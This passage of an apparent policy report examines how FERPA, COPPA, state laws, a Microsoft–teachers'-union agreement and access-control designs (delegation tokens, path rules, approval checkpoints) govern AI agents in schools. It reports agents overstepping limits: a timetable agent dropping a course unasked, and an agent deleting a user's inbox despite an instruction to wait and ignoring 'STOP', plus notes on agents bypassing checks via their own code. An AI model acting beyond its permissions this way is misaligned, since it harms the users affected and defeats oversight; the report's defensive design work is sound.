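Someone who believes a school has broken the rules can complain to the Department's Student Privacy Policy Office. The complaint must normally arrive within 180 days of the violation, or of when the person knew or should have known about it. The office may investigate, send written findings and give the school time to comply. If the school still doesn't comply, the Secretary of Education can withhold payments, seek a cease-and-desist order or end the school's eligibility for funds. The Justice Department can also sue, as it did when Miami University in Ohio planned to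 release disciplinary records.

According to an undated note in the Student Press Law Center's *Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (1974)*, no school had ever lost its funding under FERPA. The government may have avoided this penalty because it is so severe. Vendors face a more credible one. If the Department finds that an outside company improperly passed on student information, the school that supplied it must deny the company access to such records for at least five years.

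Because students can't bring these cases, judges seldom interpret FERPA directly. Many of the questions that agents raise have no court ruling behind them.

### One degree audit, four agents

How FERPA applies to the student's degree audit depends on who put the agent to work, even if the software is the same.

#### The university's own agent

If a university runs an agent on its own computers and the agent reads a student's degree audit to advise her, the university needs no consent form, because it is using its own record and showing her information about herself. Syracuse University's plan to connect its assistant Clementine to degree audits could work this way if no outside company receives the records.

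The university still has to confirm that the person asking is the student. If staff use the agent too, the university must limit each adviser to the records he or she needs. That is harder if the agent has one login that opens every student's file, because a carelessly worded question could bring up another student's audit. Under the regulations, a school without physical or technological access controls must show that its administrative policy is effective. A written instruction to the model to respect privacy would be weak evidence that the policy is effective.

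#### A vendor's agent under contract

Most universities will buy an agent or build one with a company, as the University of Arizona did with Risely. Advising is work that employees would otherwise do, so the vendor can probably qualify as a school official if the contract gives the university control over the records.

The limits on use matter more. The vendor may use the audit to advise the student, but not to sell her a tutoring package or build an unrelated product. It may reuse data after removing everything that could identify her. The vendor could argue that improving the advising agent is part of the service the university bought, so a careful university would settle this in the contract.

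Many vendors also rely on another company's AI model. If the agent sends the audit to that company, the vendor is passing on student information, which it may do only on the university's behalf and under one of FERPA's exceptions. The university therefore needs to know which companies are involved before it signs.

#### An adviser's personal account

An adviser might paste a student's degree audit into a chatbot he pays for himself and ask which courses the student still needs. The adviser is entitled to read the audit, but the chatbot's provider isn't a school official, because the university hasn't outsourced anything to it and doesn't control what it does with the data. Without the student's consent, this is very likely an improper disclosure.

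Deleting a student's name may not be enough, because information is still identifiable if a reasonable person in the school community, with no personal knowledge of the circumstances, could work out who the student is. A degree audit showing an unusual pair of majors and a transfer from a small college might identify the student. An adviser's private notes fall outside FERPA only while nobody else can see them, so dictating them to an agent could bring them under FERPA, since this arguably gives the agent's provider access.

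#### The student's browser agent

FERPA restricts what schools disclose, not what students do with their own records. If the student opens the audit in her browser and her agent reads it, the university has disclosed the record to her, and she has shared it with the agent's provider. She doesn't need a consent form for this, just as she wouldn't need one to show a friend her printed transcript.

She also loses most of FERPA's protection. Its limits on redisclosure don't apply to records the university gives to the student herself, so the provider's duties come from its own privacy policy and consumer law. A vendor under contract to the university could not use the same audit as freely.

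If the agent instead connects directly to the university's system, as a separate service with its own access token, the university would be disclosing the audit to an outside company and would need her signed consent. A general "allow access" button might not specify the records, purpose and recipient precisely enough.

Other students' information is the hardest part of this case. An agent working in a learning management system may read classmates' names, discussion posts and comments on group work, and send them to its provider without the classmates' consent. The university showed the page to a student who was allowed to see it, and FERPA doesn't regulate what she then does with the information. It is unsettled whether the university also has a duty to keep such agents out.

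### Whether an agent's logs and inferences are records

An advising agent produces information as well as reading it. It may store the conversation, a list of the pages it opened and a prediction that the student has a 70% chance of dropping out. Whether the student can inspect any of this depends mostly on whether it counts as "maintained" under FERPA.

In the leading case, *Owasso Independent School District v. Falvo* (2002), a mother objected to pupils marking each other's papers and calling out the scores. The Supreme Court held that the scores were not education records, at least until the teacher entered them in a gradebook. It reasoned that the word "maintain" suggests records that a school keeps in a filing cabinet or a permanent secure database.

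On that reasoning, a dropout prediction saved in the university's advising database is almost certainly an education record, because it relates directly to the student and the definition doesn't exclude predictions. Text that a model processes but nobody keeps after the session probably isn't a record. A log that a vendor stores for the university falls between these examples but is closer to the saved prediction, because the definition covers parties acting for the school. The log of the student's own browser agent is outside FERPA, because the agent's provider acts for her.

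Courts have sometimes read the definition narrowly. In *Burnett v. San Mateo Foster City School District* (2018), a Ninth Circuit panel accepted that emails about a student were education records only if the school had placed them in his file. A university might try the same argument about agent logs that it never moves into a student's official file.

The Department of Education has recently taken a broader view of what counts as an education record. In a March 2025 letter, it rejected the idea that a document is exempt from FERPA because it is not in the "official student record". In January 2026, it found that California's education department had broken the law through guidance that kept plans about pupils' gender identity out of the files parents could see. Venzke thought several of the Department's investigations on this subject were misplaced but agreed that the definition of education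 records is broad. If the Department applied the same reading to agents, a university could not avoid an inspection request by storing predictions in a separate database.

The right to inspect records also depends on the school keeping them. A university that deletes its agent's logs every night protects students' privacy, but leaves a student with no way to find out why the agent dropped her course. FERPA forbids schools to destroy a record while a request to see it is outstanding, but generally doesn't require them to keep records for any set period.

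### What FERPA leaves out

Nothing in the timetable case clearly broke FERPA. The agent read the student's audit with her permission, dropped a course inside the university's own system and emailed an adviser who was entitled to know about her enrolment. FERPA mainly regulates who may see student records, and the harm here came from a change to one.

FERPA requires a person's approval before an agent has a school send a transcript to an outsider who isn't covered by an exception. It has no similar rule for dropping a course, submitting an essay or accepting a loan. A university could argue that its direct control over a vendor's maintenance of records includes deciding which records the vendor's agent may change, and could write that decision into the contract. But if the university let the agent change any record, FERPA would offer the student little help.

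FERPA also doesn't make schools test a product before they use it. Clarke (2026) contrasts this with the European Union's AI Act, which treats AI in educational settings as high-risk and requires human oversight and an assessment before deployment.

### Children under 13

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, or COPPA, regulates companies rather than schools. It applies to companies that aim an online service at children under 13, or that know their service is collecting personal information from a child of that age. These companies generally need a parent's verifiable consent before collecting a child's information. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, enforces the Act and amended its main rule in 2025. Companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes.

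The amended rule requires separate parental consent before a company discloses a child's information to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The FTC explained that disclosing information to train or develop AI is not integral. Companies must also have a written security programme and a written policy on how long they keep children's data, and they may not keep it indefinitely. Biometric identifiers such as voiceprints now count as personal information, which affects any agent that recognises a child by voice.

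The FTC has long allowed schools to consent on parents' behalf if a company uses the data only for an educational purpose. It proposed writing this practice into the rule but held back because the Department of Education was planning to change the FERPA regulations. Schools therefore still depend on guidance when they consent for parents, which is one of the most common situations in a primary classroom.

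COPPA would help if an agent kept a nine-year-old's conversations for years, but it has no rule about what the agent may do on her behalf. A parent who consents to data collection hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent message a teacher. The Act also has limited effect on products meant for adults that children use anyway, because the rule applies to them only if the company knows a user is a child, and it may not know if she lies about her age.

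### State laws

States can protect students more strongly than FERPA does. California's Student Online Personal Information Protection Act, in force since 2016, applies to companies whose products are designed and marketed for K-12 schools. These companies may not sell students' information, use it for targeted advertising or build profiles of students for non-school purposes. Unlike FERPA, the law binds the companies directly, whatever their contracts with schools allow.

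General-audience services are exempt, even if a pupil uses a school login to reach them. A homework agent sold to school districts would be covered, but a browser agent the same pupil downloads at home probably would not be, even though both might read the same assignment page.

New York's Education Law section 2-d works through contracts. A company that handles student data for a public school must encrypt it, may not sell it or use it for marketing, and must tell the school about a breach within seven days of discovering it. The state can fine a company that breaks these rules or bar it from accessing student data for up to five years. The California and New York laws focus on schools, so neither would do much to protect the university student in the timetable case.

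Fewer states specifically regulate schools' use of AI. Venzke told the subcommittee that by late 2025 nearly two dozen states had issued guidance on AI in schools, but only Ohio and Tennessee required schools to adopt policies. Ohio's districts had until July 2026 to do so. Venzke opposed a federal law that would override state rules, arguing that no one drafting a single framework could foresee how AI would affect every classroom. The opposing concern is that without such a law, vendors must follow dozens of different rules and pupils' protection depends on where they live.

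### Federal guidance and proposed reforms

Federal guidance on AI in schools has mostly repeated existing duties. In a July 2025 letter, the Department of Education told schools they could spend federal grants on AI tools, such as those for tutoring, if they followed the law, including FERPA. The letter created no new rules for agents.

The Senate HELP Committee's *Learning Innovation and Family Empowerment (LIFE) with AI Act* summarises a bill that would widen the definition of education records so that families could inspect more. This might settle whether agent logs count as education records. Parents could also see parts of a technology contract before a school signed it, and the government would publish a list of vendors that broke student-privacy rules, keeping each vendor on it for five years. The summary does not cover which actions an agent may take without approval.

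Representative Becca Balint of Vermont introduced a House bill on student data and school technology in late November 2026. She said companies must be "held accountable when they fail to protect students' information" (Oliver, 2026, *Balint introduces bill on data privacy protections, tech guidelines for schools*).

### The Microsoft agreement

A private contract now contains more detailed rules for school agents than any of these laws. On 7 September 2026, Microsoft signed the National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026). The academy trains teachers to use AI and belongs to the American Federation of Teachers, a large US union. The union's president, Randi Weingarten, signed for the academy. The agreement lasts two years and has space for other companies to join.

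School districts get its protections only if they ask Microsoft to add them to their contracts. Microsoft had 90 days from signing, until early December, to make the protections available.

#### Decisions and agents

The central rule on automated decisions is that AI may not decide for teachers or students "without allowing for meaningful human review or prior approval". The "or" allows review without prior approval, so a school agent could drop a pupil's course on Monday and leave a counsellor to review the decision on Friday, when another pupil might already have the seat.

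The rules for agents are stricter. Schools must be able to switch off any feature that acts for a student, such as sending messages, submitting work or making purchases. If the feature takes consequential action outside the provider's systems, it must be off by default. An administrator may turn it on only with limited permissions, appropriate human oversight and a complete log of what it does. The agreement exempts safety features, such as software that detects threats of self-harm, provided they don't take consequential action outside the provider's systems without human review or controls the school has approved.

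Under these terms, an agent Microsoft supplied could not change a pupil's enrolment in another company's student information system unless the school had enabled it. This default would not apply to actions inside Microsoft's own products, such as submitting an assignment, although the school could still switch that feature off. Submitting an essay against a pupil's wishes affects the pupil in much the same way whichever company's server receives it.

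The agreement also lists prohibited uses, with "no exceptions", including grading without human review, automated discipline, and automated placement in courses or special education. The academy promises to tell teachers not to use AI in these ways, but Microsoft doesn't promise to build software that blocks these uses. A separate form for the academy's own use of Microsoft's products also lists autonomous action without approval as a prohibited use.

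#### Audits and remedies

Microsoft must obtain or work towards several independent certifications, mostly for security and privacy, and have outsiders test its systems each year by trying to break in. It must keep detailed enough records of access to student data to reconstruct what happened, and retain them for at least 180 days. It must tell the school within 72 hours of suspecting a breach that affects this data.

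A district with these terms in its contract can end the contract over a serious breach that Microsoft fails to fix, or seek damages. This improves on FERPA, under which neither the school nor the student can sue the vendor. The academy can also withdraw Microsoft's right to claim that it meets the standard, and announce the withdrawal publicly.

Before withdrawing recognition, the academy must give Microsoft a reasonable time to correct the problem. It can't withdraw recognition just because the correction is unfinished, as long as Microsoft is working on it diligently. Any disagreement goes to senior representatives of both sides. In an emergency, the academy or a district can go straight to court for an order to stop continuing harm.

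#### The case against it

The most serious objection is that the agreement covers only AI products designed and marketed mainly for education. It excludes general-purpose tools for office work, search and communication, even if a school buys them. Teachers and pupils use such tools every day, and a general assistant that can send email could do as much damage as an educational one. A district that believes it has adopted the standard may find that its most powerful agent is exempt.

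A security audit can give a school some confidence that strangers can't easily read its data, but it doesn't test whether an agent asks before dropping a course. The closest certification, ISO 42001, covers how a company manages AI, and Microsoft doesn't expect to have it for its educational products until the end of 2027. The 180-day minimum for keeping logs is also short. If a pupil discovers in May that an agent sent her records to the wrong person the previous September, she still has time to complain under FERPA, because the period runs from when she knew or should have known, but the log that could prove it might be gone.

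Families didn't sign the agreement, so they depend on the district to act for them. The agreement expressly gives outsiders no right to enforce some of its promises, including the promise of plain-language guides for parents. Microsoft can leave the agreement with 60 days' notice, although terms already in a district's contract would continue.

The academy's independence is also in question. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had together committed $23 million to it when the union announced it in July 2025, and an organisation that depends on a company's money may hesitate to accuse that company publicly of breaking a promise. Still, the commitments in the text seem substantive. Microsoft accepted a ban on training its models with student data, apart from a narrow exception for safety, and agreed to fund a study of fairness and accessibility that it can't edit or delay.

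The default for agents is probably the most useful part for districts. Few could negotiate such a term with Microsoft on their own, and it doesn't rely on teachers finding the right setting. Districts could improve on it by extending it to general-purpose products and requiring approval before any action that is hard to reverse, wherever the action takes place.

A school district cannot use a contract with Microsoft to control an agent that a pupil brings from home. New York and Los Angeles have paused student use of AI, and a district can enforce a rule like that on the accounts and devices it manages. On a pupil's own laptop, the district has to rely on her cooperation or on whatever limits its systems place on her login.

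## Technical limits on what an agent can reach

An agent told to ask first can still act without an answer unless a technical limit prevents it. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, told an agent to wait for her approval, and it deleted email from her inbox anyway. According to her account, reproduced in Willison (2026), she had asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest messages to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software replaces the older part of a long conversation with a shorter summary. Her instruction was lost in the process.

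Between 6:00 and 6:03 pm, Meta's director of AI safety sent four messages from her phone, the last of them "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent kept running commands. She had to run to the computer it was working on. She called the incident a "rookie mistake", according to 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her Inbox*.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, takes the incident as evidence that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily enforced, and that a person who tries to intervene may be too late. Yue's instruction was only text in the model's input. If her mail account had let the agent read messages but not delete them, the mail service would have refused every deletion, regardless of what the summary left out.

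Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) argue in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that an instruction makes a harmful series of steps less likely but does not stop the agent if it proposes one anyway. Enforcement needs a check outside the model that every action has to pass. Instructions are still useful for wishes that no permission system has a setting for, such as "don't bother my adviser unless it's urgent".

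### Impersonation and delegation

An agent that uses a student's password or signed-in browser impersonates her, because the university's system receives only her identity. With delegation, the agent has its own identity and presents a token that names both the student and the agent.

The OpenID Foundation maintains widely used login standards. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the foundation, recommends replacing impersonation, where an agent appears to a system as the user, with delegation, where it appears as an agent acting for the user. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes a token, the credential sent with a request, in which the "sub" field identifies the user and the "act" field identifies the agent. A university could then let a student drop a course but refuse the same request from her agent, and its records would show which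 of them had made it.

Few organisations work this way yet. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9% treat agents as separate identities, while 45.6% run them on shared keys, which are secret strings that several programs use. With a shared key, a university investigating a dropped course might not be able to tell which agent dropped it or which user the agent was acting for.

### The authenticated-delegation proposal

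South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, proposed building delegation from two existing standards. OAuth 2.0 governs access tokens, and OpenID Connect adds verified information about who the user is. For a student's agent, the process would run as follows:

1. The student signs in to an identity provider, such as her university's login service, which issues an ID token about her.
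2. She registers the agent with the same service, or the agent's provider does so in the background. The agent's own ID token carries a unique identifier and can also list its capabilities and limitations.
3. She issues a delegation token that refers to the other two tokens and sets out what the agent may do and until when. She signs it digitally, with a code that only her secret key can produce but that others can verify.
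4. The agent presents its credentials to a service, such as the student information system.
5. That service verifies them with the identity provider before it grants or refuses access.

Listing an agent's limitations can prevent mistakes that permissions alone would not. In one of the paper's examples, a doctor's agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with ordinary credentials. The portal gives it every record, including a specialist's video assessment, but the agent can process only text, so it produces a diagnosis without the video. If the portal had received a list of the agent's limitations, it could have requested human review of the video.

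Most users won't write a permission file by hand. South and colleagues suggest that a user describe the limits in plain language, a model translate them into exact rules, and the user check the result. For example, a user might allow access to the folders for one project but not to any financial folders. South and colleagues leave open how reliably models would translate such requests.

Researchers have since built several parts of this scheme, and *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys them. One system chooses a token's permissions by comparing their meaning with the task, which saves the user work but relies on a model's judgement. Another, SUDP, ties the user's approval to an exact description of one operation. A separate program holds the password or key and carries out only that operation, so the agent never has a credential to leak.

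Industry has moved more slowly on fine-grained limits. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, now supports a recent version of OAuth. But Otsuka and colleagues point out that an agent that signs in to an MCP server can generally use every tool on it. If a university put "read degree audit" and "drop course" on one server, an agent that needed only the audit would have access to both.

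### A token for the timetable agent

Here is a simplified token for the agent in the timetable case, with phrases where a real token would use short codes. In this version, the university's login service signs the token after the student approves its contents.

```
{
  "issuer":   "university login service",
  "sub":      "student 48213",
  "act":      "timetable agent 7",
  "audience": "student information system",
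  "allow":    ["read degree audit",
               "propose enrolment change"],
  "deny":     ["health records",
               "disciplinary records"],
  "issued":   "2026-12-07 09:00",
  "expires":  "2026-12-08 09:00",
  "token_id": "c41f"
}
```

The student information system blocks any action missing from the "allow" line, so the "deny" line is redundant at first. It becomes useful if someone later widens "read degree audit" to "read student record", because the wider permission might otherwise include disciplinary files.

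Suppose the agent asks to swap one course for another. The student information system then takes these steps:

1. It verifies the signature, which would fail if anyone had altered the token.
2. It confirms that the token is meant for this system and has not expired.
3. It asks the login service whether the student has revoked token c41f.
4. It compares the request with the "allow" and "deny" lines.
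5. It confirms that the student could make the request herself.
6. It records both identities and files the proposal for her to confirm in her own session.

In the original case, the agent's attempt to drop a course would have failed at step 4. The agent could only have proposed the change, so the student would still have had 12 credits when the agent found the required course full. It also could not have used this token to email her adviser.

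A token can only enforce distinctions that the receiving system makes. If the student information system offers "read enrolment" and "change enrolment" but no way to propose a change, the university has to build one before a token can limit an agent to proposals. The distinctions also have to match what each tool does. Yan built a program that sits between an agent and its tools. It uses a model to label each tool by its consequences, such as spending or deleting, and then applies the user's rules. On 100 tools held back for testing, many of them deliberately difficult, the main label agreed with human annotators 90% of the time and the full set of labels agreed 69% of the time. The program reads a tool's description, not the details of each call, so it can't distinguish a harmless use of "update record" from a harmful one.

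The student revokes the token by disconnecting the agent on the login service's settings page. The service marks c41f as revoked, and the agent's next request fails at step 3. Some systems skip that step to save time and check only the signature and expiry date, so a revoked token keeps working until it expires. With the 24-hour limit, that would be a day at most. A ten-minute token would be safer but would need frequent renewal.

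Theft is a separate risk, because anyone who copies a simple token can use it. Otsuka and colleagues describe a stronger kind of token that requires the agent to sign each request with a private key, so a thief would also need the key.

### Passing authority to another agent

An agent may hand part of its task to another agent. For instance, the timetable agent might ask a degree-planning agent to work out which requirements are left. Attenuation is the rule that each agent in such a chain may pass on all or part of its own authority, but never more.

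To state this formally, let a scope be the set of all combinations of action, record and time that a grant permits. *S*₀ is what the student herself may do, *S*₁ is what she grants to the timetable agent, and *S*₂ is what that agent grants to the degree-planning agent. For a chain of *n* grants, attenuation requires

*S*ₙ ⊆ … ⊆ *S*₂ ⊆ *S*₁ ⊆ *S*₀

where ⊆ means "is a subset of". The timetable agent can let the degree-planning agent read the audit for one hour, because its own token covers that. It can't grant permission to drop a course or a token that lasts 48 hours. It also follows that no agent in the chain, however long, can do anything the student couldn't do herself.

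A service can protect itself against a faulty grant by allowing an action only if it belongs to every set in the chain (*S*₀ ∩ *S*₁ ∩ … ∩ *S*ₙ). If the timetable agent wrongly issued a token for dropping courses, the service would still refuse the drop because *S*₁ doesn't include it. Tokens called macaroons enforce attenuation cryptographically, so whoever holds one can add restrictions but can't remove them.

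Attenuation limits what the next agent may do, but it doesn't make that agent trustworthy. For example, a degree-planning agent that is only allowed to read the audit could still send a copy to its own provider.

### When two permitted steps break a rule

A university might run an agent to help advisers find internships for students. The agent is allowed to read degree audits, because advisers need them, and to email employers. Suppose it reads a student's audit and then tells an employer that she has failed statistics twice. Each step is within its permissions, but together they disclose her record to an outsider without the consent that FERPA would normally require.

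To catch such cases, Kaptein and colleagues propose rules that apply to the agent's path, meaning the whole sequence of steps it has taken. They write each rule as a function

π(*A*, *P*, *s*\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

where *A* is the agent's identity, *P* is its path so far, *s*\* is the step it proposes next, and Σ is a shared record of what the organisation's other agents have done. The result is the probability that the proposed step would break the rule. Ordinary permissions are a special case that ignores *P* and Σ: the result is 0 if the type of action is on the agent's list and 1 if it isn't.

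One of their rules applies to data leaving the organisation. It gives each source a sensitivity level and divides the highest level the agent has read by the top of the scale, but only if the next step sends something outside. Suppose a university's scale runs from 0 to 4, with the course catalogue at 0 and a degree audit at 3:

| Proposed step | Ordinary permission | Path rule |
|---|---|---|
| Read the course catalogue | Allowed | 0 |
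| Read the student's degree audit | Allowed | 0 |
| Email the employer | Allowed | 3/4 = 0.75 |

The same email would have scored 0 if the agent had sent it before opening the audit. When several rules apply, their scores combine as 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…, so if a second rule scored the email 0.2 because the agent had already taken many steps, the total would rise from 0.75 to 1 − 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.8. The university decides the scores at which it allows a step, pauses it for a person to review or blocks it. If it paused every step that scored above 0.5, the adviser would see the email before it reached the employer.

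The combined score is the true chance of a violation only if the individual scores are accurate and the risks are independent. In the system the paper describes, the scores indicate seriousness, and nobody has yet calibrated them against real violations. The paper reports no experiments, and Kaptein and Khan work at Kyvvu, the company that developed the system.

The rule in the example is also crude. It depends on what the agent has read, not what it has written, so it would pause an email that only asked the employer for a meeting on Thursday. Zhou and Zhang describe more precise systems that label the data itself and track the labels into each message, though these depend on accurate labels. Memory creates another gap if the record of the path restarts with every task. An agent could then read the audit on Monday, remember it, and email the employer on Tuesday with a score of 0.

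A path rule can prevent a disclosure only if the agent cannot bypass the check. An agent that can write and run its own code might contact the mail server directly. A university can block that route for agents it runs, but it sees only part of what a student's browser agent does. For example, the agent might email an employer from her private account.

### Keeping identities out of an agent's reach

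Another approach is to remove sensitive information before the agent starts. *ITAS* (Elhaimeur and Chrisochoides, 2026) describes a tutoring system that ran for a semester in a graduate quantum computing course at Old Dominion University. Students worked with AI tutors on lectures and coding exercises, and a separate agent answered the instructor's questions about how the class was doing.

The system replaces each student's identifier with a pseudonym before it stores any activity in the analytics database. It keeps the list that links pseudonyms to real people elsewhere, and the instructor's agent has no connection to that list. The agent also cannot search the database. When the instructor selects a lesson, ordinary code runs a fixed set of queries and gives the results to the agent as text. The agent therefore could not reveal a name from the list even if it tried to follow an instruction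 to do so.

The agent was still useful. When the instructor asked about one module, it reported that a group of students had stopped watching the lecture around minute 42. The lecture moved on to systems of several qubits, the basic units of quantum computing, shortly afterwards, but every graded exercise covered single qubits. The instructor added exercises on the later material.

Pseudonyms protect students less than the design might suggest. The agent reads up to 300 characters of each chat message, so a student who signs a message reveals her name. The course had only five students, so an instructor could probably recognise some from their questions. Such records might well remain protected under FERPA's test for identifiable information. The developers acknowledge that the agent reads individual histories rather than class totals, and that they did not test it against deliberate attacks,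 such as instructions planted in a student's message.

The same idea could work for part of the timetable task. An agent can compare a degree audit with a course catalogue without knowing whose audit it is, and the university's own software could attach the student's name when it files the proposal. The idea would not work for an agent that has to write to the student's adviser about her.

### Where US standards stand

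Universities can't yet require vendors to follow a federal standard for agent identity, because work on one is at an early stage. In its February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked industry basic questions: what information an agent's identity should contain, whether that identity should last or change with each task, and how organisations should issue and revoke agents' keys.

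The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the description of a conference session on 10 November. At that point NIST was still planning the project that would demonstrate possible answers. The agency has published a summary of the comments and takes further feedback on a rolling basis, but it has yet to produce a draft description of the project, as its web page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* explains. ("SI", for "Super Intelligence", has replaced "AI" on the page.)

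Organisations can fix older faults without waiting for the result. In a post based on the comments, NIST noted that many insecure practices with agents have troubled identity systems for decades. A university, for example, can stop sharing keys between programs now.

### Problems that tokens don't solve

Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard that lets every service in a chain of agents trace an agent's authority back to the person who granted it. Services also lack a common vocabulary for permissions. If one system's token allows "manage schedule" and the next allows "edit enrolment", software can't reliably tell whether the authority has narrowed or widened. In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) propose keeping a live graph of who has delegated what to whom and checking each request against it, instead of relying on fixed tokens. That is easier within one organisation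 than across a university, an AI provider and several software vendors.

Revoking access gets harder as a chain of permission grows. When the student disconnects her timetable agent, the degree-planning agent should lose the access it received through her, but it may also work for her adviser under a separate grant. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called VERA that lets a shared agent keep its access as long as at least one independent chain of permission remains valid.

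Revoking an agent's permission may also fail to stop work already under way. The agent may send an email it prepared before the student withdrew her permission, or retry an enrolment request because it never received a confirmation. Services therefore need to check the agent's authority again when an action takes effect. Even with this check, revocation can't retrieve information the agent has already read.

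The largest gap is agents that never identify themselves. South explains that an agent working through a browser bypasses the controls that services build around tokens. If a university offered the limited token described above, students might ignore it because a browser agent can do more. Amazon's dispute with Meta over Muse shows that a large company can also struggle to make agents identify themselves.

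A university can still limit what any signed-in session may do. It could require a fingerprint or a confirmation on the student's phone before she withdraws from a course or releases a transcript, whether she or an agent is using the browser. This would add a step for students who don't use agents, and a code sent by email would be little help if the agent can read her inbox. The browser's provider can set finer limits. ceLLMate, a research system that Zhou and Zhang discuss, intercepts an agent's web requests before they leave the browser, and could in principle block a request to drop a course while allowing one to read the audit. The student would then depend on her provider to install the control and update it as the university's website changed.

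## Which actions should wait for a person's approval

A university that asks students to confirm an agent's actions on their phones must first decide which actions justify the interruption. An approval prompt is a request to accept or refuse an action before the agent carries it out. A standing rule sets in advance whether the agent may take a given kind of action freely, must ask each time, or may never take it.

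### Four tests

Someone who calls an action risky may mean that it could do serious harm, that nobody could undo it, that it affects people other than the user, or that the law or an institution reserves it to a person. Many actions raise several of these concerns at once, so people tend to treat them as one. But each can arise alone:

| What the agent does | Serious harm? | Hard to undo? | Affects others? | Reserved to a person? |
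|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a required course that has many free seats | Yes, if nobody notices | No | No | No |
| Permanently deletes a spare copy of a lecture recording | No | Yes | No | No |
| Tells a study group that its meeting has moved | No | No | Yes | No |
| Truthfully ticks "this essay is my own work" for the student | No | No | No | Yes |

A university that tested only for reversibility would send a prompt about the spare recording and none about the dropped course.

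Reversibility is also harder to judge than it looks. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have a full record of that state, whoever acted must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen the change or acted on it. A student who drops a course can re-enroll without help only while seats remain. Sending an email fails the last condition as soon as the recipient reads it.

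Waghmare and Sufi sort agents' tools into five classes, from R0 for reading to R4 for effects such as disclosure. Choosing a class for a tool takes judgement. Sufi reviewed 148 ratings in their own draft register, mostly by approving an AI model's suggestions. The new ratings matched the old ones for only 75 tools and were higher for 67 others. Some of the disagreement was about whether to count people who might notice a change.

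That disagreement matters when, for example, a primary school's agent misreads an attendance sheet and tells a father that his daughter never arrived. The agent corrects the record and apologizes ten minutes later, and until then the father believes that his daughter is missing. Yet the mistake costs no money, the record is restored, and no law requires a person to send absence notices.

Waghmare and Sufi's scheme would put a message to an outsider in the highest class, even if the sender can delete it. But it classifies a change that triggers a notification by whether someone can reverse the change. If the agent edits the attendance record and the school's software automatically alerts the father, the edit could count as easy to undo, even though the alert frightens him as much as a direct message would.

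Some disclosures are small but can't be undone. Suppose an agent filling in a scholarship form mentions that the student gets extra time in exams. The fund will probably ignore this detail, and she might have agreed to include it. But it suggests that she has a disability, and nobody can make the reader forget that.

Both actions should wait for approval. The father bears the harm of a false alarm and has no say in what the agent sends, so a member of staff should check with the classroom before the agent sends the alert. This check must be quick in case the child really is missing. The disclosure should wait for the student's approval because she is entitled to decide who knows about her disability, even if the agent expects little or no harm.

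### Where official guidance puts the checkpoints

Singapore's minister for digital development launched the government's guidance on agents at Davos on 22 January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the agency that wrote it, revised it in May after more than 60 companies commented. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is guidance for organisations that deploy agents, and it recommends human approval at four kinds of checkpoint:

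- High-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, making a final decision in health care or law, or doing something that may create legal liability.
- Irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications or making payments.
- Unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's work or choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.
- Actions that the user has chosen to approve, such as purchases above a certain amount.

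The checkpoint for unusual behaviour is valuable because no list of dangerous actions will be complete. But IMDA has no separate checkpoint for effects on other people. Its checkpoints would cover the father's message as a communication, but might miss the edit to the attendance record that triggers the same alert.

Taken literally, the irreversible category would also require a prompt for every email and payment. Dayos, a company that automates office work, took a more selective approach in one of IMDA's case studies. It scored each type of internal IT request on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review every step. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, go through without an engineer, although the employee who asked confirms the fix and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a repair and an engineer approves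 it. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees but gives no error rates, so the case shows that a company can run such a system but not whether it catches mistakes.

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook written with the consultancy Capgemini, sorts actions into permitted, conditional and prohibited. It also recommends that each organisation keep a register of consequential actions. Each entry gives the reason the action matters, whether anyone can reverse it, the checkpoint, the approver and the contact if something goes wrong. A university's entry for dropping a course might note that the student can reverse it only while seats remain, and list her as the approver and the registrar as the contact. The playbook counts effects on customers and other outsiders as consequential,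 so the false absence notice fits more naturally in this register than in IMDA's list.

The playbook also allows software to be the checkpoint. A university could program its enrolment system to refuse any agent request that would take a student below 12 credits. In the timetable case, this would have been more reliable than a prompt that the student might approve in a hurry. It would also block a student who has good reason to study part-time, so she would need a way to make the change herself.

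Valente (2026) makes a stricter proposal in *The Interposition Problem*, a post on a European Commission discussion platform. Valente wants the law to define a "non-delegable core" of actions that no agent may take alone, even if the user has agreed in advance. These actions are both fully irreversible and expressive of who a person is, such as ending an important relationship or making a permanent medical decision. The idea suits a few serious choices, but Valente's list also includes binding contracts. Read literally, it would stop an agent from buying a textbook even if the student had given permission last week.

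### Checking the people who approve

An approval step works only if the reviewer pays attention. An adviser who approves 200 enrolment changes in a row, at two seconds each, probably isn't reading them. IMDA recommends that organisations track how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions, how long they take, and whether any reviewer's decisions differ sharply from the others'.

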